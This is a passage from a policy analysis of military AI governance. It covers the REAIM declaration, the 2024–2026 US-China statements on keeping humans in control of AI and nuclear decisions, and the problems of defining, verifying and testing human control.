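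If Paragraph 8 had pushed states to hurry, endorsers should have sped up their adoption of military AI more than other states did. Testing this properly would require the dates when dozens of militaries fielded their AI systems, before and after the declaration, and many of those dates are secret. The obvious cases do not fit the prediction. Neither Israel nor Russia endorsed the Call to Action, and Ukraine did not attend the summit, according to TechSpot, yet all three were soon using AI in war. Just Security describes Israel's use of AI to find and attack targets in Gaza faster, and CFR points to new AI tools in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

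These countries were fighting, which gave them a much stronger reason to hurry than a sentence in a declaration could. They adopted military AI quickly without having admitted that slow adoption is a disadvantage, but this doesn't show that signing slowed anyone down. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 text while still at war, so a government can formally support more testing even when it has strong reasons to field weapons fast.

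The warning about premature adoption in the second half of Paragraph 8 did not restrain the United States either. The United States had endorsed the warning, but a later administration cut its test office and set up a board to waive its own rules. The country did not have to withdraw from anything first, because the Call to Action had never required it to test.

The declaration may have had more influence on governments that were just starting to think about military AI. At the consultations Afina describes, participants said the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national policies. African governments wrote many of their AI strategies in 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited the REAIM meetings. Others said REAIM had helped with legal reviews of weapons and with certification. They were speaking at events convened by REAIM's organizers, so they may have overstated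 its influence. The policies and procedures they described could also lead an army to buy AI sooner, test it better, or both.

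## American and Chinese statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China both declined to endorse the REAIM text of February 2026. But since 2024, their leaders had been making narrower statements to each other about keeping humans in control of AI.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, while China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had done with climate talks.

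That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Before the two countries resumed talks in 2026, Asia Society called this their only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents involving advanced AI multiplied.

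The Lima promise covers only the final decision. A government can keep it and still use AI to detect missiles, choose targets or advise a president. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, but on false information. In 1983, an officer who trusted the warning system more than Stanislav Petrov did might have passed on the false alarm.

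### The dialogue and the incident channel

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to China's Foreign Ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said meetings could start within four to eight weeks. In late July the governments still had not settled the dates, location or participants, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and China wanted technical talks instead of political ones.

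A government that proposes safety talks during a race may look as if it is losing. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. Kaiser Wilhelm II was just as suspicious of the tsar's appeal in 1898.

In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit later that month. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

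Both governments published summaries. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The last row of the table covers the leaders' next meeting, in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
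| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

Under the Chinese wording, the channel plainly covers ordinary failures, such as a drone that crosses a border by mistake. The American summary uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Someone who read only that summary and took the term in its usual sense might think the channel excluded such failures.

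Neither summary defines an incident, so a government could promptly report a criminal's cyberattack and say nothing about its own navy's malfunctioning patrol boat. Choosing what to report is difficult because researchers have no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* discusses an article in which the American scholar Melanie Sisson made this point.

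Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended a standing forum similar to the meetings held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. But the maritime meetings were regular, and China still canceled them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024.

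### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

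Chinese state media gave a more general account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua did not report any agreement about military decisions. Its Korean edition added that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, agriculture and energy, but did not mention military AI either.

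The two accounts are compatible. The leaders may have discussed military decisions privately, and China may have preferred not to publicize it. Bessent may also have presented a general remark by Xi as a more specific promise. A joint text would settle the question, but neither government appears to have published one by early December. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

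The only joint text from Shenzhen about weapons is a short declaration that Trump and Xi made with Vladimir Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not mention AI, and so missed an easy chance to bring Russia into the 2024 promise. They set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

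Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, which could include a written version of the promise on military AI. They can next discuss it at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in December. According to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), Xi said he intends to attend. It is unclear whether officials held the round of AI talks due in November.

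### Competing openly while promising human control

In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. But he said the promise of human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In its latest five-year plan, the Chinese government calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) argue that the two powers are in an accelerating race to build the most powerful and potentially dangerous systems because each sees AI as critical to the contest for supremacy.

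American policy fits those statements. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers abroad. The rule limits their large-scale access to those centers and requires licenses for some exports of advanced computing equipment to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

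Bessent's claim that the safeguard has nothing to do with competition is reasonable for the gravest decisions but weaker if the promise covers fast combat, where the time human approval takes matters more. If an operator needs 30 seconds to approve something that software could do in one, a president deciding whether to start a war loses almost nothing by waiting, but a ship's crew facing 50 incoming drones could lose the ship. A rival that skipped human approval could gain an advantage in that kind of fighting.

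### Whether the promises slow either side

Lonergan, writing on November 6, before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the September measures are not arms control and says she would judge them as confidence-building measures. She says the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and have no means of verification or enforcement. Her argument also applies to the promise that Bessent announced, except that a ban on autonomous major actions would restrict how a military uses AI if both sides obeyed it.

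Lonergan thinks both governments see a tradeoff because they want the military advantages of AI, including better intelligence and faster decisions, but worry about its role in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Paragraph 8 describes a similar conflict between two fears, but the second is that adopting AI too early could cause harm, which can happen without escalation.

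Other analysts are more hopeful that the two countries can agree on real limits, provided they are narrow enough. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group on defense, calls military AI the most tractable issue between them because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. But his *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) also warns that settling only what is easy today could leave them with rules that become obsolete as AI changes.

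The arms race game helps explain when a promise without inspections can hold. A government never builds if the downside of building, c, is higher than both m and d. For software that could launch nuclear weapons without a human, c is high, say 0.5, because an accidental launch would be a catastrophe. A country whose submarines can retaliate anyway gains little from the software, so m might be 0.05 and d 0.2. Even if its government were certain that a rival was building such software, it would build only if c were 0.2 or less. It therefore holds back whatever it thinks the rival will do, and does not need to check what the rival is doing.

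For drones that keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, c might be 0.2 and m 0.1, with d at 0.9 because an army whose drones stop working under jamming could lose badly. The government would then build them if it thought there was at least a 12.5% chance that its rival would. An unverified promise would have to lower the government's estimate below that level, and a remark on television probably would not. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values.

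Lonergan and the supporters of narrow limits therefore disagree less than they seem to. The two countries can accept human control of nuclear launches because neither gives up much, but for the same reason the promise hardly slows their military programs. It may still prevent a dangerous mistake. Chinese leaders might fire earlier in a crisis if they wrongly believed that American missiles could launch themselves. A clear statement that officers repeat in regular meetings could make that belief less likely.

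A vague statement may not help. Michael Swaine helped to organize a crisis simulation, described in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026), in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This happened even though the participants were presumably paying close attention to each other's signals.

Xiao argues that the United States and China must move beyond the security dilemma before they can build confidence about AI. The Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea suggests that this condition is too strict, since both navies followed useful rules while they continued to compete. But some arms control was usually in force alongside those rules. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House says nuclear-armed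 states are investing more in deterrence than in cooperation.

### What counts as a human decision

In one interview, Bessent described the Shenzhen promise in three ways: humans take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, AI may not be autonomous in major actions, and a human must be involved before a major operation is "launched". The first version could cover a single drone strike, while under the third a general could approve a campaign and then leave AI to choose thousands of targets.

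He did not define "major" either. Sinking an aircraft carrier surely counts and jamming one radio probably doesn't, but a cyberattack on a power grid is harder to classify, because it may cut power to hospitals without destroying anything. An action can also become major after it starts. If two autonomous patrol boats exchange fire, their governments could end up in a crisis even if neither navy had planned a major operation.

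"Involved" is weaker than "control", the word in the nuclear statement. An officer who has to approve 1,000 suggested targets in a ten-hour shift has 36 seconds for each, with no breaks. The officer is involved in every decision but can do little more than check that the suggestion looks plausible. If David Petraeus was right about who made the final decision in Minab, the strike on the school would have complied with at least one reading of the promise.

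Verification is a harder problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a dispute from early 1963, when American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The two sides settled that summer for a partial ban that allowed tests underground, where they were hardest to detect. Instruments could at least detect the shock from a large underground explosion, but a missile launched by software alone looks the same in flight as one that an officer approved.

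A rival could inspect a drone and find a program that waits for an operator's approval, but the owner could remove that step the next day with an update. Records of past approvals would be better evidence, although governments could forge them and would not want to show an enemy how they choose targets. For now, each country has to rely mainly on the other's self-interest. This is fairly reassuring for nuclear launches, since leaders rarely want to give up authority over their most destructive weapons, but it is much less reassuring for drones that face heavy jamming.

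### What the promises mean for testing

None of these statements requires either country to test a system before fielding it. A military could keep a human involved and still deploy software that failed half its trials. It could also meet the Pentagon's target of making new models deployable within 30 days, as long as someone approved each major action.

Officials might argue that the software needs less testing because an operator will catch its mistakes. Suppose a program misidentifies 10% of targets. An alert operator who catches nine out of ten mistakes reduces the error rate to 1%. If the operator has come to trust the program and catches only two out of ten, the rate is 8%. Testing the software alone would give 10% in both cases, and a ministry that assumed its operator was alert would expect 1%.

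A serious promise of human control would therefore require more testing. Testers would need to put operators under realistic time pressure, give them some false recommendations and count how many they reject. They would also need to cut the radio link to see whether a weapon stops, returns or keeps attacking. Neither government has publicly promised such trials. The AI dialogue would be a good place to compare methods for them, because sharing methods would reveal less than sharing results.

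The incident channel could also help with testing if the two countries use it for more than emergencies. If a Chinese drone ignored an order to turn back and the United States learned why, American testers could look for the same fault in their own drones. But the countries would have an incident to report only after one of them had fielded a faulty system.
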